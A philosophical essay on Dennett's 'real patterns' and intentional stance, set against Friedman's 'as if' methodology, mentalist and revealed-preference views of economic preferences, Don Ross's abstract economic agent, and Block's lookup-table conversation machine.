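Dennett did not give a precise account of what makes a pattern real until 1991. Before that, he had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point, not a piece of matter, but physicists calculate with it successfully. The comparison settled little, because the critic Peter Smith replied that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske, another critic, replied that they are real. Dennett points out that anyone can define such points at will, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. Centres of gravity should be taken more seriously than that point because they help us describe real forces.

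Dennett's main figure shows six frames, A to F. The same program printed all six. It prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, so that five black squares appear side by side. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". He also had the program get some of the dots wrong at random. Reading notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) give the noise as 25% for A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. The squares in D are almost perfect, while F looks like pure noise.

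To decide whether the pattern is real, Dennett asks how many bits, or binary digits, it takes to send a frame to someone else. Sending the colour of each dot in turn takes 900 bits and works for any frame. D can be sent in a shorter message: ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts data as random if no description is shorter than the full listing. A pattern is real if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

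The cost of such a description has two parts. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes it as

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the rule, or model, L(D | M) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the exact data D, and TDL is the total. The corrections soon become expensive. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so a plain list of the 90 or so wrong dots in frame B would already cost 900 bits and save nothing. Better codes exist, however. If each dot has a chance p of being wrong, the corrections cost on average at least

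900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits, which gives these figures for Dennett's frames:

| Frame | Noise | Minimum bits for the corrections | Bits for the full listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 900 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 900 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 900 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 900 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 900 |

We also have to send the rule, which is short. So bar code is a real pattern in frames A to E, though only just in E. In F the corrections are as long as the full listing, so stating the rule only adds length. Gładziejewski adds that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest description for every data set. So we can prove that a pattern exists by producing a shorter description, but we usually can't prove that there isn't one.

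Often we don't want an exact copy and can tolerate the noise. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts from the bar code pattern in data as noisy as frame E, so he is wrong about 33% of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that bar code is only an appearance. But if they bet a dollar a dot at even odds, Jones can expect to make 34 cents a dot and Brown 90. If Brown's method is so laborious that Jones can make three bets for each of his, Jones makes $1.02 in the time that Brown makes 90 cents. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how much we lose from errors and how much work the calculations take.

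This closely resembles Friedman's advice to weigh extra accuracy against the resources needed to get it. One of Dennett's examples of an oversimplification that may be attractive despite a high error rate is the assumption that people in markets are perfectly rational and have perfect information.

He then moves from dots to minds using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from the physical stance by applying this rule. But some groups of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", keep their identity as they travel across the grid, and designers can build machines out of them, including, in principle, a computer that plays chess.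 William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a machine of this kind that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

We could predict what that screen will show by calculating the state of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move in our heads. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly and stray debris may break the machine. But even though we know the physics completely, as Nozick's Martians do, we can still discover the chess game in it. Dennett thinks people are similar. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but we have no hope of predicting it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the chemistry from his eye to his muscles.

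### The thermostat that grows

Dennett argues that a system's insides matter even when its behaviour has the pattern. His example is a thermostat. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Strictly, it can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to one, so nothing inside it determines whether its states are about temperature, water level or speed.

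Now suppose engineers improve the device. They give it an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The device is now very hard to interpret as the controller of a water tank, because nothing about the tank corresponds to the shivering people or to Winnipeg. Each new sense or option rules out more interpretations. Eventually only one is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

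The improvements also require changes inside the device. An eye that can deal with any scene, and not only with shivering people, needs far more complicated machinery behind it. If we move the finished device to different surroundings, its internal states will change in response. So if we can predict a system across many kinds of situation by ascribing many beliefs to it, it must have an internal organization that tracks its surroundings in detail. Dennett calls such internal states representations because of their role in regulating the system's behaviour. We can ascribe beliefs before we find any representations. Once we see that the intentional stance works, we try to interpret some of the internal states as representations.

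Dennett sees no sharp line between the thermostat and us. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a condition that would help to draw one. He describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiological account probably wouldn't unite these episodes and set them apart from the rest of the animal's behaviour, but the fact that it wants food does. An ordinary thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already unites everything that ascribing a desire to it would.

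### Two claims about belief and the brain

Many philosophers consider it obvious that beliefs must be structures in the brain. Dennett thinks they are treating two empirical claims as one. The first, which he considers beyond reasonable doubt, is that people's behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that another pattern in the brain, with roughly the same structure, produces the pattern in behaviour. He thinks some version of this second claim will turn out to be true, though only a very loose one, and that nobody has proved it.

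The best-known version is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. It holds that each belief is a brain state made of parts, as a sentence is made of words, and that reasoning is a physical process that operates on these parts. Dennett's best argument for it starts from the difficulty of designing an intelligent system. A machine that handles 10% more inputs may need to be many times more complex. The brain has solved this problem with a finite number of cells, so it must have an economical and extendable way of representing things, and human language is the only such system that we know of. Dennett summarizes the argument as "what else could it be?" He considers this a good reason to pursue the hypothesis, but notes that every model of this kind so far has run into the same explosion of complexity.

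By 1991 he had an alternative. He started with a picture in which black dots were densest around five evenly spaced positions and thinned out gradually between them. He then repeatedly placed a small window on the picture at random and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. The picture sharpened into something much like a bar code, although no step specified where an edge should go. Dennett suggests that beliefs may get their sharp edges in a similar way. What goes on in the brain may be complicated and quite unlike a sentence, and it may look definite only because people have to express it in separate words, as the customer had to give a number of beans. The picture shows that this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it does happen in the brain.

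Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* illustrates the difference between the two claims with three cases. Mary is a person, Ruth has a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but behaves the same way. The intentional stance gives the same predictions for all three, so its success with Sally can't show that she is built like Mary. On Dennett's account, Sally still has the same beliefs as Mary.

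Dennett does care what is inside a believer, though his account of the stance can suggest otherwise. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes a passage in which Dennett treats the success of the stance as a practical matter, and Gładziejewski's summary says that beliefs are real because they let us predict people without tracking their inner processes. Both are accurate about how we use the stance. But Dennett also wrote in 1971 that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it assumes rationality, which psychology has to explain. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that something in the brain can understand messages. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence. She has to repay it by finding mechanisms that do the same job without understanding anything, or her theory will contain a little man in the head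 whose intelligence is as mysterious as ours.

His two papers are in some tension here. In 1971 he wrote that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design, but in 1981 he wrote that success severely constrains what is inside. The claims are compatible if success across many situations rules out simple designs, such as the thermostat's, but we still have to look inside to find out which complex design the system has.

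Dennett thought that economics also assumes intelligence without explaining it. In 1971 he described it as the social science with the greatest predictive power, but said that it is not a psychological theory and "presupposes what psychology must explain". He did not criticize economists for this, since they had never set out to explain intelligence.

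## Two later positions: mentalism and Don Ross's combined view

Dennett said that economists presuppose rational agents without explaining them. That leaves open what the preferences and beliefs in economic theory are. Mentalists answer that these are real mental states, which explain what people do. The philosopher and economist Don Ross thinks that economists are right to ignore what goes on in people's heads, and that Dennett's intentional stance justifies doing so. Like the mentalists, Ross thinks preferences are more than fictions, but he thinks the agent that has them is usually not a person.

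### What mentalists reject

Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) defends mentalism against behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe behaviour. Psychologists and linguists largely gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, but many economists who work on revealed preference still hold some version of it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They hold that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory.

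The 2012 draft by Dietrich and List names Friedman as a pioneer of behaviourism in economics, along with Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson. The later version keeps the list but doesn't discuss Friedman's 1953 essay. The label fits him poorly, because a behaviourist says that a firm's goal is nothing more than its behaviour, whereas Friedman said that his hypothesis could be right whatever motivates the managers. Even if he was an instrumentalist about the hypothesis, he did not deny that managers have motives.

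Dietrich and List argue, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that the evidence for a theory is distinct from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could accept choices as her only evidence and still treat them as evidence of preferences. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since a choice presumably reveals something other than itself.

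Dietrich and List therefore separate two claims that are both called revealed preference. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. A mentalist can accept this, though Dietrich and List see no good reason for the restriction, since every science finds new kinds of evidence as it develops. The second, which does conflict with mentalism, is that choices and patterns in them are the only things economic theories give us reason to believe in.

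### From economic theory to real preferences

Their positive argument relies on the notion of a theory's ontological commitments. A theory can be treated as a set of sentences, and a model as one way the world could be in which all of them are true. Theorists set aside models unrelated to what they meant. The theory's ontological commitments are whatever appears in all the remaining models. For example, the standard theory of particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it, because the theory could not be true without it.

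With this notion, Dietrich and List argue as follows:

1. Our best economic theories of decision-making have, among their ontological commitments, relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should treat the commitments of our best theories as real, at least provisionally, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

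They conclude that we should treat preferences and beliefs as real, at least provisionally, for the same kind of reason that we treat quarks and bosons as real.

Their claim about economic theories is plausible. Expected utility theory needs a utility function and a probability function to predict which road the driver takes. Newer theories that draw on psychology change or add to these functions, but they still contain something that serves the same purpose.

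So far, though, we have only mathematical functions, and someone might grant that they correspond to something real but deny that it is anything in the driver's mind. Dietrich and List reply that this objection misunderstands what mental states are. A belief represents the world from the agent's point of view, and a preference motivates the agent's actions. According to functionalism, anything that plays such a role is a mental state. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing the role is good evidence of being a mental state.

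I expect a behaviourist to object here, but the objection seems too quick. In the theory, a utility function ranks the options so that the highest-ranked one matches the choice, whereas a person's preference moves her to act. A function can match her choice even if no preference moves her to make it. The driver's settled tendency to take road B is real, and we can represent it with a ranking, but it isn't obvious that this tendency motivates her to take the road.

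The claim about normal science expresses what Dietrich and List call the naturalistic attitude. To find out what exists in some area, we consult our best theories of it and accept that the things they posit exist. Someone who accepts a theory and then asks whether those things really exist has asked "one question too many". A critic may still reject the theory, but then has to say what evidence counts against it.

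The argument supports only the best explanation, so it doesn't commit anyone to believing that leaves want sunlight. Friedman's hypothesis that leaves are arranged as if they sought sunlight works in many cases, but their growth explains their positions better and doesn't involve desires. Likewise, if competition between firms with good and bad habits explained prices better than the pursuit of returns did, the argument would give us no reason to believe that firms pursue returns.

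Another objection to mentalism is that economists know their theories of choice are inaccurate. Dietrich and List answer that physicists also simplify when they describe a planet or a volcano, yet nobody doubts that planets exist. This is a good answer if the theory leaves out some of what moves people, as Friedman's law of the falling ball leaves out air resistance. It doesn't help if the theory names the wrong cause, as Friedman's hypothesis about leaves does by treating them as if they deliberately sought sunlight.

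Dietrich and List only briefly discuss whether economics is a normal science. They say critics of economics might deny that it is one, but scientifically minded economists probably won't. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg did deny something close to this, and Ross developed his own view partly in reply.

### The guest who takes the smaller apple

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that mentalism makes a difference in practice. A guest at a dinner party, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. At home, he would take the largest.

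No ranking of the apples fits these choices, because he takes the medium apple when the small one is available and then takes the small one when the medium one is available. But he isn't irrational. He may rank pairs of an apple and a situation, so that "the medium apple when it is the largest" is a different option from "the medium apple when there is a larger one". He may want the largest apple but follow a rule against taking it. Or he may want the other guests' approval. All three explanations imply the same choices at the party.

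Gul and Pesendorfer would treat explanations that agreed on every possible choice as the same explanation. Dietrich and List think one could be right and the others wrong. The explanations credit the guest with different thoughts, so his honest answer about why he chose as he did would depend on which explanation is right. One may also fit better with what we know about manners, or they may imply different choices in situations we haven't yet observed. For example, if the guest thinks he is alone in the kitchen, a wish for approval gives him no reason to leave the large apple, but a rule he has made his own still does.

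That last kind of evidence is also a choice, so a behaviourist could use it too. The example supports mentalism most strongly when the guest's choices can't distinguish between the explanations and only his own account can. Even then, Dietrich and List have shown only that we ordinarily think there is a fact about his reasons. A behaviourist could still reply that economists have no use for that fact.

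They answer with a distinction they take from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets the observed behaviour right through processes that don't match the real ones, while a homeomorphic model gets the processes right as well. Wakker writes that Friedman's arguments for paramorphic models are legitimate if we only want to predict a limited range of phenomena fixed in advance. He recommends homeomorphic models if we want concepts that will also work in research nobody has yet thought of. This criticism is fairer to Friedman than the behaviourist label, and it fits his own idea of a range of validity.

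A theory can match the processes without describing the brain. Dietrich and List disagree with some neuroeconomists, who study the brain activity behind economic choices and hope that theories of neurons will replace theories of preference. When a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it believes there is food there and wants to eat. If the owner moves the food to the living room, we change the belief and predict that the cat will go there. We wouldn't know how to make the same change in a description of its nerves and muscles. Dietrich and List cite Dennett in support, since he too thinks that we take the intentional stance because it suits what we want to explain. Ross also claims Dennett as an ally, but he disagrees with mentalists about what economics is for.

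### Are preferences evaluations or patterns of choice?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman reaches the mentalists' conclusion in a different way. He takes preferences to be comparative evaluations that explain choices. A person who prefers road A to road B has judged A better, taking into account whatever matters to her. Dietrich and List report that in 1998 he denied that preferences and beliefs are hidden in the way electrons are. He considers them part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs, because they play virtually the same role in economics as in everyday talk. Dietrich and List agree that preferences and beliefs are real but think a further argument is needed to answer a sceptic about everyday beliefs and desires.

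The main difficulty for anyone who identifies preferences with choices is that choices also depend on beliefs, as the driver's do. If she takes road A, the longer route, because she wrongly thinks road B is jammed, her choice doesn't show that she prefers the longer journey.

In 2021 the philosopher Johanna Thoma replied that this line of criticism shows only that economists must refer to the agent's mind when they describe the options. The driver was choosing between "20 minutes for certain" and "probably 40 minutes, possibly 10", and her preference between those options can still be a pattern in her choices. Thoma calls this position a limited mentalism and thinks the reasons for using revealed preference still hold.

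Beck (2024) disagrees. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he distinguishes three strategies in recent philosophical defences of revealed preference and argues that all of them fail. Thoma does seem to have answered the objection about beliefs, but another remains. If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it is hard to see how it could explain them. "She took road A because she tends to take road A in such cases" helps us predict the next case but does little to explain why she took it in this one.

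### Rosenberg's challenge

Rosenberg argued in a 1992 book that economics is not an empirical science. Economists share rigorous standards for judging one another's work, but he thought these standards were internal to the field, like those of mathematics, and did not come from discoveries about the world. If he is right, asking whether economists have found real preferences makes as little sense as asking whether geometers have found real triangles.

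In *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, Ross (1995) answers that economics is an empirical science but that philosophers have misidentified what it studies. Most had assumed that it studies human behaviour. Ross thinks Rosenberg's criticisms should make us revise this assumption substantially, and that this is a good reason to ask what economics is about, whereas philosophers had mostly asked how economists know things. His title refers to Dennett's real patterns.

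### An agent that is not a person

Ross describes these objects in more detail in a later essay, *The Economic Agent* (2012). There, an agent is a reference point for ascribing a utility function, meaning whatever we attach a consistent set of preferences to when we build a model. Its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. Also, if the agent gives up y and something else, c, to get x, it must never give up x and c to get y.

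The rule applies to complete states of the world. Sen's guest doesn't break it, because a table with a large apple and a table without one belong to different states. But an economist can always avoid a contradiction by describing the states in more detail, so she can use the rule to test the ascription only if she decides in advance how to describe them.

This definition doesn't mention a body, a brain or feelings. Ross argues that economists gradually dropped these from their concept of the agent. In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons treated the agent as the side of a human being that consumes and enjoys material goods. Pareto reduced it to a disposition to consume in certain patterns. In the 1930s and 1940s, Samuelson tried to do without the agent by deriving preferences from observable demand in the market as a whole. Economists brought it back because game theory, the study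 of choices whose results depend on what others choose, requires players with different aims. Models of whole economies also required participants who could rank every possible state of the world.

Many behavioural economists, who bring psychology into economics, think the economic agent has always been a person. They have found that people misjudge probabilities, choose differently when a problem's wording changes, and change their plans as a reward gets closer. They infer that standard theory is wrong about its subject. Ross thinks these findings undermine the standard idea of an agent only if the typical agent is a person, and that economists' practice shows it isn't.

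| What economists treat as one agent | What they split it into when its choices are inconsistent |
|---|---|
| A firm | Its chief executive and its shareholders |
| A household | Husband and wife |
| A country | Producer lobbies and groups of politicians |
| A person | Competing interests within the person |

Economists also treat a country's whole population as one "representative" agent, or a group of neurons as an agent. Even starfish can count as agents, because they pursue prey and escape from predators in highly rational ways, though they have no brains to do the calculations. Ross says that their movements, together with their surroundings, produce the result that a calculation would recommend. This closely resembles Friedman's example of the leaves, except that Ross is willing to call starfish "perfectly respectable agents".

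One of his arguments concerns models of whole economies, in which participants never change their rankings. If an agent is defined by its utility function, a change in the function produces a different agent. A woman who loses her taste for opera is still the same woman, so she and the agent can't be the same thing.

Someone trying to give up smoking illustrates his last row. Suppose she values a cigarette at 4 and a clear chest the next morning at 6, and divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Ten days before a party, a cigarette there is worth 4/11, or about 0.36, and the clear chest is worth 6/12, or 0.50, so she plans not to smoke. At the party, the cigarette is worth 4 and the clear chest 6/2 = 3, so she smokes. If she had instead reduced the value of a reward by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, she would have ranked the two rewards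 the same way at the party as she had ten days before.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie models this as a game between a short-range interest in smoking and a long-range interest in stopping. The short-range interest may gain by getting her to a bar, and the long-range one by getting her to go jogging. Ross points out that these interests are not parts of the brain. Ainslie infers them from what the whole person does, and they last only as long as the behaviour that would satisfy them is still possible.

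### What counts as a foundation in economics

An objector can say the table supports the behavioural economists. When a firm fails to act consistently, economists explain this by looking at the people in it, which suggests that people were the real agents. Ross considers this his opponents' strongest argument. He replies that it works only if economists treat models of people as more authoritative than models of other things, and that in practice they don't.

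His example is the gravity model of trade, which goes back to the economist Jan Tinbergen in 1962. It predicts the value Mᵢⱼ of the flow of a good from country i to country j:

Mᵢⱼ = α · Yᵢ^β · Yⱼ^γ · Nᵢ^ζ · Nⱼ^υ · Dᵢⱼ^σ · Uᵢⱼ

Here Y is a country's income, N its population, D the distance between the two countries and U a random error. Economists estimate α and the exponents from data. For years, the equation's only justification was that it worked. Economists did not accept it as a proper part of trade theory until they could derive it from the behaviour of countries that try to get the most from their resources. Once a derivation convinced them, they didn't ask for a further one in terms of firms or people. Ross concludes that economists who ask for "microfoundations" want an equilibrium among agents that optimize, whatever those agents are.

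This is good evidence of what satisfies economists but weaker evidence that they are right to be satisfied, since a model of people might still predict how trade would react to something new. Ross would probably accept a model that did. He says that economists may count as an agent anything in a successful model that gives "predictive leverage" and connects the model with other established ones. Friedman preferred the growth explanation of leaves for nearly the same reasons.

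### Ross on Friedman

In the 2012 essay, Ross discusses Friedman by name only briefly and relies on Mäki's reading. On this reading, Friedman was an unusual kind of instrumentalist. The usual kind doubts that things like bosons exist, but Friedman took for granted that consumers, firms and prices exist and that anyone can see them. He doubted only that economic theory, though useful for predicting what they will do, describes them truly. Ross accepts this reading but says that Friedman was wrong.

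Ross thinks that economists' ordinary-looking words refer to abstractions. In an example he borrows from the economist Bernt Stigum, we know from experience what salary we received last year, but we have to work out our income, which economists define as the most we could have spent during the year without ending it poorer than we began. An economic agent is an abstraction in the same way, so we can't shake hands with one as we can with a person.

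If Ross is right, Friedman didn't need to excuse the theory of the firm for describing managers falsely, because it never described managers. But this would not correct a wrong prediction. If a baker sets prices by adding $2 to the cost of every loaf, the theory still gets the price wrong when flour becomes more expensive, even if we say that the agent is the bakery and not the baker.

### Why Ross turns to Dennett

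In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) restates his long-standing claim that the intentional stance offers the best defence of the core methodology of mainstream microeconomics. He adds that economics in turn shows how the stance works as a basis for a science of behaviour. He connects this with what he calls the subtle relationship between behaviourism and realism about beliefs and desires.

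Ross's account of the agent suggests why he prefers Dennett to the alternatives. If preferences had to be states in a brain, economists could not ascribe them to countries or starfish. If they were only convenient fictions, Ross would struggle to answer Rosenberg, because nothing in the world would make one ascription better than another. On Dennett's view, we can ascribe preferences to anything whose behaviour has the right pattern, and whether it has the pattern is an objective fact. Ross can therefore follow Samuelson in ignoring psychology without concluding that preferences are unreal.

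In his examples, Dennett ascribes a desire for wine or for a safe journey, but economists need numbers. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, propose a quantitative version of the stance as a general approach to judging whether people are better off when their choices don't fit standard theory. For the driver, this would mean ascribing a probability that road B is clear and a value for each minute saved. The same choices can still fit many combinations of the two numbers, which is a problem for this version as it was for the simpler one.

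Ross had already used the idea in *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021). He argues there that it is not economists' job to assess whether people are rational in general, which he leaves to a philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle. Economists are interested in whether choices are consistent in a technical sense. He blames philosophers' decision theory, which borrowed its structures from microeconomics, for encouraging the belief that the two must be rigorously connected. He differs here from Dennett, whose predictor begins by asking what a rational agent ought to believe and want.

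### Hands and Lagueux

The 2021 paper is a reply to the historian of economics Wade Hands. In 2013, Hands criticized the newer defences of revealed preference as accounts of normative economics, the study of which policies are better. He called Ross's wider philosophy "the elephant in the room". Ross answers that economics serves public and corporate policy and is not meant to guide people's private lives. He thinks this also explains why economists aim at welfare rather than well-being.

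Ross and Hands had already argued about history. Ross's 2005 book on economics and cognitive science links his view to Samuelson and to the economist Lionel Robbins. Hands called the link gratuitous and historically misleading. In *Reply to Hands*, Ross says that Hands ignored how critical the book was of both men, and that the objection about Robbins works only if two historical theses have to be identical before anyone may associate them. In *Rejoinder To Ross*, Hands (2009) returned to Ross's connection of Robbins's theory of individual choice with ordinal utility theory, which uses only the order of a person's preferences.

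Hands may well be right about Robbins, but that would not weaken Ross's view much. In the 2012 essay, Ross says he is offering a philosophical reconstruction in light of present-day economics and making no claim about what earlier economists intended. So his case has to rest on how economists work now.

Lagueux (2008), in *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics*, asks whether the 2005 book could revolutionize the methodology of economics. He traces its challenge to the traditional conception largely to Dennett. He therefore discusses Dennett's ideas about consciousness and about how being an agent relates to being a self. He then tries to rehabilitate two parts of the traditional conception.

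Ross thinks policy should serve particular people, because most of them mainly care about how their own lives go. He also grants that if the preferences in a model of the economy don't at least idealize people's preferences, it is unclear why anyone should care whether the economy satisfies them efficiently. A household modelled as one agent can get more of what "it" prefers while the wife gets less of what she prefers. Ross notes that treating couples as single consumers often leads to misguided welfare policy. Economists can ignore the wife's separate preferences when they predict how much bread the household buys, but not when they advise on family benefits.

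## Whether the ascribed beliefs and goals are real

Ross holds that an economist may ascribe preferences to a household even though the household itself has no mind. Friedman would presumably have been content to say that the household buys bread as if it had preferences. Dennett's view implies that the household does have them if ascribing them predicts a wide range of its behavior well.

### Two attitudes to "as if"

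Friedman uses "as if" to separate what he claims in a hypothesis from what it would be silly to claim. He remarks that leaves have not been to school to learn the laws of science, and he doesn't claim that they have. He also says that managers don't literally solve the economist's equations, but he leaves open whether they are trying to earn the highest returns.

Dennett starts from a similarly mixed collection, which includes people, clams, chess computers, apple trees and lightning. He says that where there are late spring storms, you should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best one, and used this principle to protect Dennett's water pump.

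Dennett admits that some of these ascriptions are metaphors or even "outright frauds", but he refuses to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did. He says this would be "a Sisyphean labor" unless somebody ended it by decree. He thinks it more interesting that the strategy works at least a little even in the worst cases, whereas we learn nothing new by applying it to some objects, such as a lectern.

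The best support for this refusal is Dennett's series of devices from the thermostat to us, in which no single improvement turns a device into a believer. The series shows that there is no sharp line, but there can still be a difference, just as some men are bald even though no single lost hair makes a man bald. Dennett can accept this because he thinks that systems differ enormously in degree. But then little remains of his disagreement with Friedman about leaves. Friedman says that leaves don't seek sunlight but grow as if they did. Dennett could say that they seek it to such a slight degree that the statement hardly matters, and both would expect to find the same leaves in the same places.

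Friedman and Dennett disagree less about the billiard player than their wording suggests. Friedman applies "as if" to a process, working through formulas, that the player need not carry out. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe to the player a wish to pot the ball and a belief that this shot will do it, and leave open how he arrives at the shot. So Dennett can agree that the player only behaves as if he calculated. But he would object to saying that the player only behaves as if he had the wish and the belief, if these also predict what he does in hundreds of other situations.

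### Where four positions differ

| | Is the behavioural pattern objective? | Do the ascribed states exist? | Must anything inside match them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Yes, and evidence decides whether the predictions hold | Not in leaves, and the hypothesis about firms doesn't say | No, the cause can be anything that produces the same result |
| Dennett | Yes, though one has to take the stance to see it | Yes, because having them consists in being predictable in this way | Not state by state, but predicting a system widely requires a rich organization inside it |
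| Ross | Yes | Yes, as the preferences of an abstract agent, usually not a person | No |
| Mentalists | Yes | Yes, as mental states | Yes, something has to play the role of the belief or preference, though it need not be a separate part of the brain |

All four agree on the first question, so none of them thinks that predictive success is in the eye of the beholder.

Dennett's answer to the second question has an exception for people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. One example is a smoker who insists that cigarettes won't harm her but keeps putting off a chest X-ray. Dennett says there is no fact about exactly which belief she has about her lungs, whereas a strong realist would say she has a definite one, even if we can't discover it. Dennett adds that this indeterminacy is itself a fact about her, because it depends on how well each interpretation predicts what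 she does, and two may do equally well.

Dennett thinks such ties hardly matter in practice for human beings, and cites a comparison by the computer scientist John McCarthy. The more text we have in a secret code, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. Seeing a driver take road B once is like having a very short text, so more than one account of the driver's beliefs and goals may fit.

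### Block's stored list

If being a believer is just being predictable in the right way, then two systems that would behave identically in all circumstances must have the same beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, presents a counterexample to a very similar view of intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. On that view, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says to it. He then describes a machine that can do this for an hour over a teletype:

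1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep only the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
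4. When the person types again, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He compares it with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first to move, makes the same move against the second, and then uses the second's reply against the first. He seems to be a genius until we learn how he does it. Block would accept that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours, and he excludes only certain kinds of process.

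The machine causes Friedman no difficulty. The hypothesis that it replies as if it were Aunt Bertha works very well for one hour, and it doesn't assert that anyone is thinking. Ross counts as an agent anything to which we can attach consistent preferences, so he too can use the machine in a model without deciding whether it thinks. Mentalists can say that we drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Nothing in the machine plays the role of a belief that it is raining, because each stored string is used in only one conversation, and so none guides its replies across many different ones.

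Dennett is in a harder position because he wrote that reliable predictability is all there is to being a believer. *True Believers* doesn't discuss Block's machine, but its remarks on complexity suggest a reply. If the person has only a thousand possible things to type at each turn, and there are thirty turns in an hour, the programmers have to prepare for 1000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the machine. Anything that does hold such conversations must use compact general principles, as Dennett thinks the brain must.

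This makes a good conversation excellent evidence of a rich organization inside the speaker, but it doesn't show that the definition is correct. Block claims only that the machine is possible in principle, and he anticipates the complaint that this is a strange sense of "possible". If the machine meets Dennett's condition and still has no beliefs, then having beliefs is not the same as meeting the condition, even if the condition is reliable for everything that actually exists. The objection may not matter to someone who only wants to know which real things have beliefs.

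Dennett also tends to distrust differences that don't affect what a system can do. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) discusses Cog, a humanoid robot that a group at MIT was building. Dennett says that if Cog can find a thorn in its finger, recognize it as bad and quickly remove it, the complaint that it still lacks some indefinable quality will not impress its builders. This is a fair answer to critics who can't say what is missing. But Block can say what his machine lacks, and anyone could check by opening the machine and finding the list.

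A better reply is that the intentional stance predicts Aunt Bertha will keep talking in the sixty-first minute, when the machine has run out of strings. Block says that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length. A longer conversation would still expose each such machine, unless its list lasted a whole human lifetime, in which case this reply fails too. Dennett therefore has to either accept that a machine with a lifelong list would be a believer or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. Adding that condition would bring him much closer to the mentalists.

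### A body run from Mars

Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio. A radio also gives sensible answers if there is an intelligent person at the other end, but that person has to hear each question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their thinking before the conversation began. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gives an example closer to the radio, a body that behaves like an ordinary person's but is operated by remote control from Mars. Most people would say that the body itself believes nothing, although we can predict its movements well by ascribing beliefs to it.

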